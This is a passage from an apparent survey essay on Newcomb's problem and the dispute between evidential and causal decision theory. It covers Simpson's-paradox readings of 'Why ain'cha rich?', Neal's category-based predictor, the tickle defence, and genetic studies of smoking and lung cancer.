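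Schwarz denies that you would prefer the drink in both cases. If you hear that you will die and decide against the armour, you should expect to die without it, quite possibly in an attack it would have stopped, so the decision looks like a mistake. If you decide to buy it, you should expect to die anyway, so the money looks wasted. Schwarz therefore thinks the news that you will die leaves you with no stable preference. If you hear that you will survive, armour is still worth buying to prevent injuries, although he thinks you could reasonably skip it if you don't care about injuries. He admits that he doesn't have a proof that CDT always satisfies his principle.

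A shorter reply is that armour affects whether you survive, but taking a box doesn't affect whether you carry a gene. The reasoning against the armour repeats the mistake of the student who decided not to study. If we restrict the principle to questions whose answers you can't influence, the armour case is no longer a counterexample. But the friend argument then depends on the same distinction between causes and signs as the dominance argument, so an evidentialist who rejects one has little reason to accept the other.

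### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The simplest argument for one-boxing is that it has the higher expected value, $900,000 against $101,000. This argument has the same weakness as Lewis's complaint about managing the news. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that the "expected return" here is the value that EDT assigns to an act. Anyone who says that rational people maximise it is therefore assuming that EDT is correct.

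One-boxers' second argument starts from the fact that most of them end up rich and most two-boxers do not, which everyone can foresee before choosing. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), reported that one-boxers used to taunt people like him with the question in his title. Wells presents the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which EDT's good advice best explains why its followers end up richer on average.

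Luck can't explain the gap between what one-boxers and two-boxers win. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow imagines a conversation between Erica, who one-boxed and won a million, and Chloe, who two-boxed and won a thousand. Chloe remarks that she could have won $1,001,000. Erica replies that the more often they played, the closer their average winnings would get to the expected values.

But those averages combine carriers and non-carriers. In the population of 1,000, the people in each group won these amounts:

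| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | $0 each (50 people) | $1,000 each (450 people) |
| Non-carriers | $1,000,000 each (450 people) | $1,001,000 each (50 people) |
| Average over both groups | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxers won $1,000 more than one-boxers among both carriers and non-carriers, but averaged $799,000 less overall. This is Simpson's paradox, the same reversal as in Yudkowsky's figures for chewing gum. It arises because nine in ten two-boxers were carriers, who could win at most $1,000, while nine in ten one-boxers were non-carriers, who were sure of at least $1,000,000.

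If the same proportion of one-boxers and two-boxers had carried the gene, the reversal would disappear. With half of each group carrying it, one-boxers would average $500,000 and two-boxers $501,000, which are the values CDT gives. With nine in ten carrying it, the averages would be $100,000 and $101,000. Two-boxers average $1,000 more whenever the proportion is the same in both groups.

### Which comparison should guide you?

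Not knowing whether you are a carrier doesn't by itself make the overall averages the right comparison. You know that you are either a carrier or not, and that two-boxers did better in both groups. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know whether a patient has the CGTA gene should still recommend gum, because gum lowers the risk of death with or without the gene.

The comparison within groups isn't always right either. If we sort students like the one who decided not to study by whether they passed, those who didn't study did better in both groups. She should still go by the overall average, which favours studying, because studying makes her more likely to pass. The arithmetic has the same pattern as in the gene version, so we can't use it to decide which comparison is right. Causalists look at whether the choice affects which group a person ends up in, as studying does but two-boxing doesn't,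 since it has no effect on whether someone carries the gene.

Evidentialists can reply that the doctor's recommendation doesn't come from the patient's genes, whereas your choice comes partly from your genes. If you one-box, you join a group in which nine in ten people found the million. If a researcher instead tossed a coin to decide which boxes each person took, the choice would be no evidence of the gene, and evidentialists would agree that two-boxing is better. The two sides therefore disagree only about choices that the gene helps to produce.

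Erica and Chloe trace their disagreement to when two people count as facing the same choice. Erica thinks they must have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Carriers and non-carriers know the same things, so she groups them and compares the overall averages. Chloe thinks it is unfair to compare people who had different amounts of money in front of them. By the end of the conversation, she concludes that rational people stand out for the wealth they create over the long run, which may differ from the wealth they end up with.

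Ahmed objects that nobody can justify comparing only people whose opaque boxes had the same contents without assuming CDT. Schwarz concedes this in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post that shares Lewis's title, but adds that Ahmed can't justify sorting people by what they know without assuming EDT. He concludes that arguments of this kind always beg the question. Adam Bales similarly argues in *Richness and rationality* (2018) that the taunt doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

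I think the within-group figures still count against the taunt, even if they don't prove CDT.

 The taunt was supposed to persuade people by the record alone, and the record contains both comparisons.

### Did everyone have the same opportunities?

Lewis answered the taunt by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because for most of them there was no million to take when they chose. He agreed with Gibbard and Harper that if someone predicts irrational behaviour well and rewards it richly, irrational people will get rich. He preferred "pre-rewarded" to "rewarded", because the money is in place before the irrational act and the act doesn't cause it.

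Wells develops this reply with a case he calls Bluecomb, in which an observer puts the million in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to one-box and others tend to two-box. One-boxers will then be much richer on average, but because of their eye color rather than their decisions, and each of them gave up $1,000 for nothing. Wells then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem scans for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, and he explains their wealth in the same way. His account also fits the two-boxing gene, since the opaque box held the million for non-carriers but not for carriers, whatever they chose.

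Bluecomb shows that a difference in average wealth can have nothing to do with good decisions. But it is a weaker parallel because, as Wells notes, people know the colour of their own eyes, so EDT also recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. Evidentialists can accept his explanation of that case and still say that cases where the property is hidden are different.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, questions whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get the million. He starts with a type of story that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. A neurosurgeon called Black wants Jones to vote for Obama and has put a chip in Jones's brain. Jones can't decide to vote for McCain unless a certain pattern appears in his brain first. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones choose Obama. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for Obama without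 interference. Many philosophers would say that he still had no opportunity to vote for McCain, because Black had ruled it out.

Ahmed turns this story into Newcomb's problem in two steps. First, Black controls the voting machine rather than controlling Jones, so that if the chip detects the pattern, both buttons will record a vote for Obama. Jones can press McCain's button, but he has no opportunity to record a vote for McCain. Next, Ahmed replaces the votes with money. Obama's button pays $1,000 and McCain's pays nothing, but if the chip detects the pattern, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Pressing McCain's button is now one-boxing. Jones presses Obama's button and gets $1,000. By the same reasoning as before, he could have pressed McCain's button, and he had no opportunity to press it without getting the million. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get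 the million.

This conclusion depends on accepting that Black took away Jones's opportunity in the original story. Causalists can deny this by saying that you have an opportunity to get something only if you would get it by acting differently while everything outside your influence stayed the same. On this definition, Jones had no opportunity to get the million, but he did have an opportunity to vote for McCain, since Black was not in fact interfering. Ahmed accepts that this is consistent, but doubts that lacking an opportunity in this sense excuses a bad result. He cites a case by the philosopher William MacAskill in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both.

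His argument also fits the two-boxing gene less well than the brain chip. Nobody can press McCain's button unless the pattern appears first, but 50 of the 500 one-boxers in the running example were carriers and left with nothing. Ahmed allows for some chance. He points out that a prisoner has no real opportunity to escape through a door whose combination lock has 100 million settings. But one in ten one-boxers missed the million, a far greater chance than the prisoner has of opening the lock.

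### When evidentialists end up poorer

Lewis thought that nobody could turn the taunt against evidentialists in quite the same way. Suppose a predictor announces that it will leave a million only for people who make whichever choice EDT rejects. If you believed the announcement, making that choice would be excellent evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it. EDT can't both reject and recommend the same choice, so the story is contradictory. Evidentialists can therefore never be in the position of causalists in Newcomb's problem, who know that the act they reject is the one that goes with riches. For this reason, Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

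Other philosophers have since found cases in which evidentialists do worse without anyone rewarding irrationality. Schwarz discusses one by Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT recommends the Red Sox whichever you hear, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. CDT recommends the Yankees. Over many games, people who bet on the Yankees gain an average of 70 cents a game, and people who bet on the Red Sox lose an average of 70 cents.

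This is Simpson's paradox again, but with the two theories' positions reversed. Red Sox bettors do better among winners and among losers, but worse overall. EDT now uses the comparison within groups, because you know which group you are in. CDT doesn't, because your choice of team affects whether your bet wins. Ahmed replies that a gambler who has heard the prediction can't foresee doing worse by betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz answers that this reply judges success by EDT's own method of calculation.

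Wells wanted a case in which everyone has the same opportunities. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and paying has no benefit. A predictor has guessed whether you will pay and has set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects you not to pay, and off if the box holds the bill and the predictor expects you to pay. In the other two cases, a second coin toss determines whether the light is on.

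Suppose the predictor is never wrong and you see that the light is on. Paying would then show that the box holds the cheque, for a certain gain of $3,000. Not paying would leave a one-in-three chance of the bill, for an average gain of about $2,667. EDT therefore recommends paying. If the light is off, EDT also recommends paying, for an average loss of about $3,667 instead of a certain loss of $4,000. But before seeing the light, an evidentialist would rather not pay for the box, so they will give up $2,000 to avoid looking. A causalist looks and takes the box without paying. Although a fair coin determines what is in the box for both of them, over many rounds the causalist gains an average of $1,000 a round and the evidentialist loses an average of $1,000.

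Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells had not described a single decision problem in which his claim is true. He also offered a case in which causalists have equal opportunities and end up poorer. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), Weatherson takes Ahmed's complaint to be that the two players start with different evidence, because each knows which theory they will follow later. Weatherson points out that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a committed causalist expects an empty opaque box and a committed evidentialist expects a full one. If the complaint defeats Wells's argument, it also defeats the original taunt.

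Weatherson also built a game that avoids the complaint. A player sees how a fair coin landed and announces "up" or "down". An opponent who has reliably predicted the player's strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed. After heads, every theory recommends "up". After tails, EDT recommends "down", because the player gets 44 units if the opponent predicted "down" but an average of only 34 from "up" if the opponent predicted "up". But the EDT player's announcement then always reveals how the coin landed, and that player averages 42. Gallow's version of CDT recommends "up" after tails too, so the opponent learns nothing from the announcement and guesses at random. The player gets 400 when the opponent guesses wrong after heads, which raises the CDT player's average to 127.

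If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the EDT player would do better on average, even though this prize is available only after heads, when both theories give the same advice. Weatherson concludes from this that evidentialists can't consistently use average winnings to choose between theories. He doesn't conclude that EDT is false.

### Newcomb University

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play that makes both theories look ridiculous. Professor Causey shows a visitor, Ms. Neutra, around a building and keeps putting a finger in the electrical outlets and getting a painful shock. Each outlet scans the brains of people who approach. If it predicts that you will touch it, it gives you a shock when you do and a slightly worse one if you don't. If it predicts that you won't, it gives no shocks, and it plays a pleasant melody if you do. Touching is better whichever prediction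 the outlet made, so Causey touches every outlet. Nobody has ever heard the melody, and the people who walk past don't get shocked.

A week later, Neutra visits Professor Evidentia, who wants to minimise the number of shocks people receive. Evidentia gets ready to fire a stun gun at Neutra. Last week, a device on the ceiling predicted whether Evidentia would shoot, and gave Neutra 20 shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Shooting now is therefore good evidence that Neutra escaped those shocks. Neutra remembers what happened and begs her not to shoot. Evidentia admits that she would agree if she had Neutra's memories, but she starts to pull the trigger, and covers her ears when Neutra tries to tell her what happened.

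The first scene dramatises "Why ain'cha rich?" and the second dramatises the friend argument, with the friend as the person who gets hurt. Neutra thinks both professors are irrational. The professors reply that their situations have the same structure, so anyone who condemns one of them should approve of the other. Elga agrees, and concludes that defenders of either theory must explain why the opposite answer is so tempting, as well as make their own attractive.

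Elga suspects that readers don't fully believe the descriptions. An outlet that looks ordinary might be ordinary, and if Causey took that possibility seriously enough, both theories would recommend leaving it alone. A similar doubt could affect judgements about the boxes. Suppose you slightly suspect a trick in which taking the transparent box makes the million disappear. If there is a 50% chance that the million is there, CDT would recommend one-boxing once your credence in the trick exceeded 0.2%, because the expected loss from taking the transparent box would then exceed the $1,000 inside it. Some people who feel drawn to one box may be responding to such a suspicion, in which case their intuition is not evidence for EDT.

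## Could such a predictor exist, and whose record is evidence about you?

Elga suspected that readers do not fully believe stories like these. Some philosophers go further and doubt that anyone could reasonably believe they face such a predictor. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation has all the features that people naturally read into Newcomb's problem. Ahmed devoted a chapter of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* to realistic cases, and Neal quotes Ahmed's view that the problem "never has faced and never will face any real person". According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, the only realistic cases Ahmed accepts are versions of the prisoner's dilemma.

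José Luis Bermúdez opened Ahmed's 2018 collection, *Newcomb's problem*, with a chapter called "Does Newcomb's Problem Actually Exist?" The blog post *against newcomb* (2025) lists his five requirements. One act must be better than the other in both states. The worse act must still pay more in the good state than the better act pays in the bad one. The acts must have no influence on the states, yet each act must make one of the states more probable. Finally, EDT and CDT must disagree. Bermúdez adds that the person choosing, not just an outside observer, must be able to see the disagreement.

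According to Gallow, Bermúdez thinks realistic cases fall short because people can get all the readily available information about the prediction before choosing, often by noticing their own desires. Their choice then gives them no further information about the prediction, so EDT and CDT both recommend two-boxing. Bermúdez therefore challenged his opponents to provide "a fully described decision problem" that meets his requirements, and to explain how a rational person could arrive at the necessary probabilities. Neal takes up this challenge in his paper.

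### A predictor that sorts people

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories and predicts each person's choice from how others in their category have chosen, so it needs no insight into individuals. Four yes-or-no attributes give 16 categories: whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is shorter than 180 cm, and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres. An attribute can help predict a choice without affecting it. Height probably doesn't affect the choice, but shorter people are more likely to be women, and women might choose differently from men.

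The method works only if one-boxing is more common in some categories than in others, which seems likely. A forum post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, reports that philosophers and atheists lean towards two boxes, while theists and LessWrong readers lean towards one. The two-boxing gene case has two categories, carriers and non-carriers.

The obvious rule is to predict each category's more common choice. The trouble is that this usually makes the predictor better at recognising one kind of chooser than the other. Here is one of Neal's examples, scaled to 1,000 people:

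| | One-box | Two-box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger category | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Smaller category | 110 | 90 | 200 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The obvious rule is to predict two-boxing for everyone in the larger category and one-boxing for everyone in the smaller. The predictor is then right about 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). To make these rates equal, it has to randomise. It can still predict one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category, but also predict it for a random 13.9% of the larger one. This identifies about six more one-boxers and misjudges about 106 more two-boxers, so accuracy is 77% for both groups, the highest equal accuracy these categories allow. Overall accuracy falls from 87% to 77%.

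Sometimes the predictor must predict against a category's majority to be accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose 40 of the 100 people in one category one-box, while all 900 in the other two-box. A predictor that followed the majorities would predict two-boxing for everybody and be right 96% of the time, but it would be wrong about every one-boxer, which is the kind of accuracy Levi complained about. If it instead predicts one-boxing for 94% of the small category, most of whom two-box, it is right about 94% of one-boxers and 94% of two-boxers.

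Neal's predictor finds out how each category chooses by lying to a sample of people. It tells them that they face a real predictor with, say, 70% accuracy, backs this up with fake evidence, and watches what they do. It doesn't simply ask them what they would do, because people's answers to hypothetical questions often differ from their actual choices. If the sample's choices would not allow 70% accuracy, the predictor tries a lower figure on a new sample, and continues until it can achieve the accuracy it claims. Later participants can then have good evidence for the stated accuracy, and the figure is true. Neal admits that the process might never settle on a figure above the 50.05% that EDT requires, since people might become less predictable each time the claimed accuracy falls, but he sees little reason to expect this.

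More attributes should allow better predictions, but 20 attributes produce over a million categories, far too many to sample one by one. If each attribute is linked to the choice separately from the others, and the attributes are linked to one another only in pairs, a statistical model with 231 parameters can replace the full count. The predictor can then group people by their estimated probability of one-boxing and count the choices in each group in a fresh sample, so that errors in the model do not distort the final figures.

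Shafir and Tversky's experiment provides weak evidence about whether such a predictor could exist. The program that had supposedly analysed the students' choices did not exist. But the experimenters later found a simple rule that, applied to the students' earlier answers, would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal notes, they chose the rule using the same 40 students, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

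### What you know about the method

A good record is not enough to make EDT recommend one-boxing, because EDT uses your own credences given everything you know. Neal's condition, that nothing else you know should bear on whether the prediction is right, connects the two. If B stands for everything you know and R for the predictor's accuracy, the condition is

P(correct | one-box and B) = P(correct | two-box and B) = R

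The condition fails if you know both your category and how often the predictor predicts one-boxing for that category. In the first example, someone who knew they were in the larger category would have 13.9% credence that the million was there, whichever act they chose, so EDT would recommend two-boxing.

If you don't know your category, Neal's condition holds exactly, even if you know every other figure the predictor uses. If you one-box, you join the 150 one-boxers in the table, and the predictor is correct for 77% of them. People generally know their age and height, but Neal thinks they could easily be ignorant of their brain volume or gene variants. A hidden property is therefore the simplest way to satisfy his condition.

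Suppose you know your category but not how its members choose. Your own choice is then a sample of one from the category. If at first you considered every proportion of one-boxers equally likely, one-boxing would raise your estimate of that proportion from a half to two thirds, before you allow for what the predictor's accuracy tells you. The more one-boxers your category has, the more likely it is that the predictor expected you to be one. Neal calculated the resulting credences for a predictor with 70% accuracy:

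| What you know about yourself | Credence that the predictor is right about you |
|---|---|
| Nothing about your category | 70% |
| Your category, one of two equal halves | 70% |
| Your category, the smaller of two, with 20% of the population | 63% |
| Your category, one of two equal halves, and a trait the predictor ignores, shared by 20% of people | 56% |

The lower figures arise because a predictor can reach 70% overall while doing worse with a minority. Strong opinions about how people choose can shift the figures further. In Neal's most extreme case, you know that you are in the smaller category and expect two-boxing to be common, especially in the larger one. Your credence that the predictor is right is then 77% if you one-box but only 29% if you two-box, because you were already fairly sure that it predicts one-boxing for people in your category.

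Neal's condition clearly fails here, yet EDT still recommends one-boxing. The million has a probability of 76.9% if you one-box and 71.3% if you two-box, so EDT values one-boxing at $769,000 and two-boxing at $714,000. Bermúdez's requirements are looser than Neal's, and this case could meet them.

### People who think they are exceptions

In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) imagine a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. The first contestant, a single parent, notes that most people who take one box win the million, so she takes one and wins it. The second contestant is a philosophy graduate student whose classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant's choice. When the host asks whether Cassandra knew about her studies, the student replies that they were the only thing Cassandra asked about. She reasons that she can't change what is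 in the opaque box, takes both boxes, and leaves with $1,000.

Neal points out that the student is not facing Newcomb's problem, though the story seems to mock two-boxers. She knows what Cassandra asked, and she has learned from her classmates' scorn how philosophy students choose. Before she decides, she can work out from this that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so she should take both boxes under EDT too.

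Neal tries to repair the story by supposing that the student has just arrived from a career in military intelligence and doesn't know what other philosophy students think. She could then treat her own choice as a sign of theirs. But her unusual past also gives her reason to think she isn't typical. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students and still have no skill at predicting former intelligence officers, because there are too few of them to affect the average.

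Most people can find something unusual about themselves. In Neal's examples, one person encountered fringe religious ideas as a child and thinks this made their mind work differently. Another invents a clever new argument for two-boxing and doubts that a predictor who knows only their category could have foreseen it. The more accurate the predictor, the harder it is to believe that you are an exception. A predictor that is right 90% of the time could fail for nearly a tenth of the population, but one that is right 99.99% of the time can have very few exceptions. Neal suggests that the predictor could keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that an "unusual" trait is common within one of them.

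Even if you think yourself unusual, EDT recommends one-boxing unless you also think that the predictor does no better than chance with people like you. At 56%, the lowest figure in the table above, EDT still values one-boxing at $560,000 and two-boxing at $441,000. Gallow describes a suggestion by Reuben Stern that comes close to meeting this condition, which is that you should regard yourself as unpredictable to the extent that the norms of practical rationality apply to you. You would then be one of the few people whom the predictor can't read, and EDT would recommend two-boxing. Gallow accepts this but denies that it explains the dispute, since CDT recommends two-boxing whether or not anyone can predict you.

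Viger and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from rationality. They argue that a rational person's beliefs and desires fit together over time, so the final choice belongs to the same process that Cassandra examined. They compare the choice to a golfer's follow-through, which happens after the ball has left. A golfer who plans to stop at impact will still hit the ball badly. The comparison gives some support to the idea that someone who has studied your mind in depth could predict your choice. It gives much less support when the predictor has asked only one question, because your choice could fit everything else you think and still have little to do with what you study.

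### A record left by people who had not heard of the gene

The student's reference class is the group whose record she treats as evidence about herself, and the question is whether it should be philosophy students or former intelligence officers. In a footnote, Neal quotes Ahmed's view that someone facing Newcomb's problem has no evidence that relevantly distinguishes them from everyone else who ever faces it. With a gene, there may be an obvious distinction. Suppose the 1,000 people in the running example chose without having heard of the two-boxing gene, whereas you have read the study. Their record shows how the gene affects people who don't know about it, but you do know about it.

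This difference could matter a lot. Ahmed argued that if a lesion causes smoking, it must do so even in people who have never heard of it, so it must work through their desires rather than their theory of decision. If the two-boxing gene also works through a desire, someone who knows this might discount that desire, and the old frequencies might not apply to them.

However, even a small chance that the old pattern holds for informed people is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Let s be your credence that the gene affects informed people as strongly as it affected the 1,000, and suppose that otherwise it doesn't affect their choices at all. Then the probability of being a carrier is 0.8 × s higher given two-boxing than given one-boxing. This difference exceeds EDT's threshold of 0.001 whenever s is greater than 1 in 800. If s is 10%, the expected value under EDT is $540,000 for one-boxing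 and $461,000 for two-boxing.

That calculation ignores the possibility that learning about the gene reverses its effect. Perhaps the people most inclined to two-box are also the most alarmed to read about a two-boxing gene, so they switch to one-boxing. If you think a reversal of equal strength is just as likely as no change, the two possibilities cancel out, and your choice is no evidence of whether you have the gene. A study of uninformed people therefore supports one-boxing only if you have some reason to think the gene's influence is more likely to persist than to reverse. That seems reasonable to assume about most genes, but you can't infer it from the study's figures.

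Studying informed people would be better. In *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Oesterheld specified that the study covered people who had faced problems like yours. The first subjects would have no earlier study to read, so the researchers would have to make one up, much as Neal's predictor does.

Neal describes a history that would make the record in the smoking lesion problem evidence about you. In his story, everyone once believed, without good evidence, that smokers got cancer more often but that smoking wasn't the cause. Everyone also wanted to smoke, but only some did. Researchers later found that the correlation was real, and a randomized trial confirmed that smoking did no harm. Interviews showed no difference between smokers' and non-smokers' beliefs or desires. The lesion must then have affected how people made decisions, and since those people had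 all believed in the correlation when they decided, their record would apply to you too. Neal concedes that this story is implausible, but he thinks it isn't much less plausible than the usual one.

You can narrow your reference class only so far. If it contained only people who knew about the gene and followed EDT without error, they would all one-box, and there would be no two-boxers to compare them with. This is partly why Neal requires the participants to include people who reason badly. Such people are probably easy to find, because whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, many people have disagreed with it for decades.

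### Can deliberation leave the record intact?

*against newcomb* argues that nobody can rationally believe they face Newcomb's problem. To believe in advance that the prediction will match your act, you need to know of some mechanism linking the two. If that mechanism makes your deliberation irrelevant, you have no decision to make. The post claims that if your deliberation can still affect what you do, you can't know in advance that the prediction will match.

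Neal's predictor is a good reason to reject the last step. The people it sampled also had time to think and were free to change their minds. If 77% of them still chose as predicted, that figure already reflects the effects of deliberation. Pollsters can similarly forecast how a group will vote while its members are still deciding. You would need a reason to think your deliberation was less predictable than theirs, which is again the question of whether you are an exception.

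Neal has therefore answered much of Bermúdez's challenge. He describes the problem in full and shows how a rational person could come to have the probabilities it needs. He hasn't shown that people would keep those probabilities given what they know about their own minds, and he calls it an empirical question whether anyone could meet his condition in practice. He claims only that such a case is easy to imagine without any fantastic elements. An imaginable case is enough to test decision theories, but it doesn't refute Ahmed's claim that nobody will ever face one.

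### One prediction for everybody

Neal thinks you should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories, and he argues this with a simpler "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for a whole population. It puts the million in every opaque box if most people one-box, and leaves every opaque box empty if most two-box. Suppose you know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. You consider yourself typical, and you start with a credence of 0.5 in each possibility.

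If you one-box, your credence that most people one-box should rise to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 0.8. Two-boxing is equally good evidence of a two-boxing majority. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, while CDT recommends two-boxing as usual. In a population of 1,000, people would win these amounts:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Most people one-box | $1,000,000 each (800 people) | $1,001,000 each (200 people) |
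| Most people two-box | $0 each (200 people) | $1,000 each (800 people) |

In both populations, every two-boxer ends up richer than every one-boxer, so the "Why ain'cha rich?" objection to two-boxing doesn't apply. One-boxers expect to be rich and two-boxers expect to be poor only because they treat their own choice as evidence of what the majority chooses.

An evidentialist could revive the taunt by supposing the game is played in many towns, half with each kind of majority. Across the towns, one-boxers would average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. But this comparison mixes people from rich and poor towns, just as the earlier one mixed carriers and non-carriers. The impersonal problem makes the case for comparing people within a town more vivid, but it doesn't prove that this is the right comparison.

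Neal then asks what could link your choice to the majority's. If the population were the adults of Toronto, the link might be the city's climate, genes shared by its older families, or a book many people had bought. Neal thinks that if you knew exactly how these causes worked, you would clearly take both boxes, just as you would clearly smoke in the lesion case. Since this is true however the causes work, he concludes that you should also take both boxes when you don't know how they work. He thinks this is harder to see than in the lesion case because a person either has a lesion or doesn't, whereas the possible links between Torontonians are endless.

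The strongest evidentialist answer is Ahmed's reply to the philosopher John Pollock, who had argued similarly about a predictor that reads a gene. Your act is a symptom of what is in the box before you learn the relevant facts, but not afterwards. Ahmed concludes that choosing before and choosing after are different problems, and that it can be rational to choose differently in them. Anyone who says that this change makes no practical difference has already assumed that EDT is wrong.

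This answers Neal's last step, which relies on the same principle as the argument from the friend who has looked inside the box. It doesn't answer his challenge to people who would smoke in the lesion case and one-box in Toronto, who still have to say how the cases differ. They could say that they would already have learned about the lesion from a craving, whereas they have no comparable evidence about the majority. That reply doesn't work for Neal's version of the lesion case, in which everyone has the same desire to smoke.

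Elections may be the closest real-life case to an impersonal problem. Ahmed suggests that people vote partly because they take their own vote as a sign of how others will vote. His evidence includes a 1992 Canadian referendum, in which students who planned to vote Yes expected a higher Yes vote than did those who planned to vote No. Bermúdez replies, in a footnote quoted in *against newcomb*, that the students may have planned to vote Yes because they expected Yes to win and wanted to join the winning side. He also doubts that staying at home is the dominant choice, since people vote out of loyalty and duty as well as to affect the result.

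### Fisher's gene

Geneticists can now check Fisher's suggestion that a genetic common cause leads separately to smoking and to lung cancer. For smoking to be harmless, as in the lesion story, this common cause would have to explain the whole correlation between the two.

A candidate for such a gene lies in 15q25, a region of chromosome 15 that contains genes for receptors that respond to nicotine. *Multiple Independent Loci at Chromosome 15q25.1 Affect Smoking Quantity* pooled data on 38,617 smokers and found that variants in this region were associated with how heavily people smoked. Other researchers had already linked the region to lung cancer. The variants might cause cancer by a separate route, as Fisher's suggestion requires, or only by making people smoke more.

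Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011), in *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, compared 4,343 lung cancer patients with 1,479 healthy people. Each copy of one variant was associated with 44% higher odds of lung cancer and, among the patients, about one extra cigarette a day. They calculated that the extra smoking was enough to explain the higher odds.

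They also looked at people who had never smoked, since a variant with its own route to cancer should harm them too. In six studies of never-smokers, with 2,405 patients and 7,622 healthy people, each copy of the variant was associated with 9% higher odds of cancer. The confidence interval ran from 6% lower to 28% higher, so the true effect could easily be zero. This fits a chain in which the gene increases smoking and smoking causes cancer. In that case, smoking less prevents cancer, so EDT and CDT lead to the same choice.

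Other findings leave room for a separate route. *Association study of nicotinic acetylcholine receptor genes* found that among African-Americans who had never smoked, one variant in the region was associated with 58% higher odds of lung cancer. *Role of Nicotine Dependence* compared 661 patients with 1,347 other people who had smoked, and found that nicotine dependence accounted for only about 15% of the association between the region and one type of lung cancer. But the other 85% need not come from a separate route, because dependence is an imperfect measure of how much smoke someone inhales.

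*Lack of Associations of CHRNA5-A3-B4 Genetic Variants with Smoking Cessation Treatment Outcomes* reports that the main variant was associated with higher levels of cotinine, a marker of nicotine intake, but not with the number of cigarettes people smoked. Carriers may therefore take in more nicotine from each cigarette, which wouldn't show up in a count of cigarettes. The paper also proposes that the variants might affect cancer directly, for example by changing how cells grow and survive.

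Even if there is a separate route, these variants don't fit Fisher's suggestion, because they seem to affect how much smokers smoke rather than whether people smoke at all. Wang and colleagues found no significant association between the variants and starting to smoke. Among the healthy people in their study, 59% of current and former smokers had at least one copy of the main variant, compared with 61% of never-smokers. A predictor that expected only carriers to smoke would have been correct for 59% of the smokers and 39% of the never-smokers. That averages 49%, below the 50.05% that EDT requires to favor one-boxing even with Newcomb's prizes.

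## Does knowing your own desires remove the evidence?

Nozick's endnote about the would-be scholar undermines his own example. If the man's preference for academic life is as strong a sign of the gene as his choice would be, choosing baseball doesn't even bring good news, because he still has the preference and therefore the same reason to fear that S is his father.

Nozick then gave two requirements for a better example. First, the man must be unable to estimate from his preferences how likely he is to have the inherited tendency, so that his only evidence is his parents' genes or his actual decision. Second, if he decides against the act that the tendency favours, it must be unlikely that he has the tendency, even though he decided that way only because of what the decision would indicate. Nozick could not see how to fill in the scholar's story so that it met both requirements.

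Defenders of EDT later used this difficulty to support the theory, arguing that if your preferences already reveal the hidden property, your act is no longer evidence of it, so EDT gives you no reason to give up a harmless pleasure.

### The tickle defence

Suppose the gene in the smoking lesion case makes people smoke only by giving them a strong urge to do so. You can feel whether you have this urge, so you can infer whether you probably have the gene before you decide whether to smoke. Smoking then gives you no further evidence about the gene. EDT therefore has nothing to count against the pleasure of smoking and recommends it, as CDT does. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. A tickle is any sign you can detect by introspection that gives you the evidence about the hidden property before you act.

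The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns values to the four outcomes in the smoking case. Smoking without getting cancer is worth 1, avoiding both is worth 0, smoking and getting cancer is worth −9, and getting cancer without smoking is worth −10. If your credence in cancer is 0.8 given that you smoke and 0.2 given that you don't, EDT values smoking at −7 and not smoking at −2.

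For example, those credences fit a population of 800 people in which half have the gene, everyone with the gene gets cancer, and nobody else does.

| | Smokers | Smokers with cancer | Non-smokers | Non-smokers with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong urge | 350 | 315 (90%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| No strong urge | 50 | 5 (10%) | 350 | 35 (10%) |
| Total | 400 | 320 (80%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |

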